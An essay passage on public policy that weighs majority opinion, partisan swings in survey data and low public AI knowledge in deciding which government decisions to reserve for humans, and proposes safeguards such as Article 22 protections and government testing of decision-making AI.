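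One argument against letting the majority decide which decisions to reserve for humans is that minorities may bear the consequences. Seventy per cent of Pew's respondents would give AI a role in searching for benefit fraud, but most of the risk of a false accusation falls on claimants. The families whom Dutch officials falsely accused were a small part of the electorate. A majority could also harm other people's health by insisting on human control, for example by making everyone wait for a doctor to read scans that AI reads better.

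Opinion can also shift with politics. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers they were confident AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, it was 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while the overall figure stayed at about 46%. This may well be because the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between. A list of decisions reserved for humans would not protect anyone for long if it changed with every election. But some preferences do cross party lines. In 2026, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI.

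The public's limited knowledge of AI is a weaker objection. Rutgers respondents correctly judged an average of only 48% of 12 statements about AI, and daily users averaged 49%. But voters don't need to know how a language model works to want an elected person to set their taxes, and democracies don't require people to pass an economics test before they vote.

People may lack a chance to examine the details. In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people who knew little about two AI bills a tool for exploring them. When asked what they would change, participants mostly raised practical questions, such as what a bill covers and who would enforce it. People would have the same questions about a list of decisions reserved for humans, and asking them how much of a role AI should play can't answer those questions.

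The majority's preference should carry most weight for general rules, where human control does little harm. A parliament already votes on tax bands, and having members examine the choices in a draft adds days or weeks without causing deaths. The preference should carry less weight where human control would cause serious harm, or where the majority wants to automate decisions about a minority. Article 22 handles the second problem sensibly by letting a parliament authorise automated decisions but not remove all protection from the people they affect.

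Governments can also set conditions for using AI without reserving the decision for humans. In a survey by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, 79% favoured requiring decision-making AI to pass a government test before anyone uses it. The test would check for biased decisions, security weaknesses and possible breaches of regulations. This would suit software that looks for benefit fraud, since investigators can count its false accusations. It would be much less useful for an AI that proposes tax bands, where the main choice is about values.
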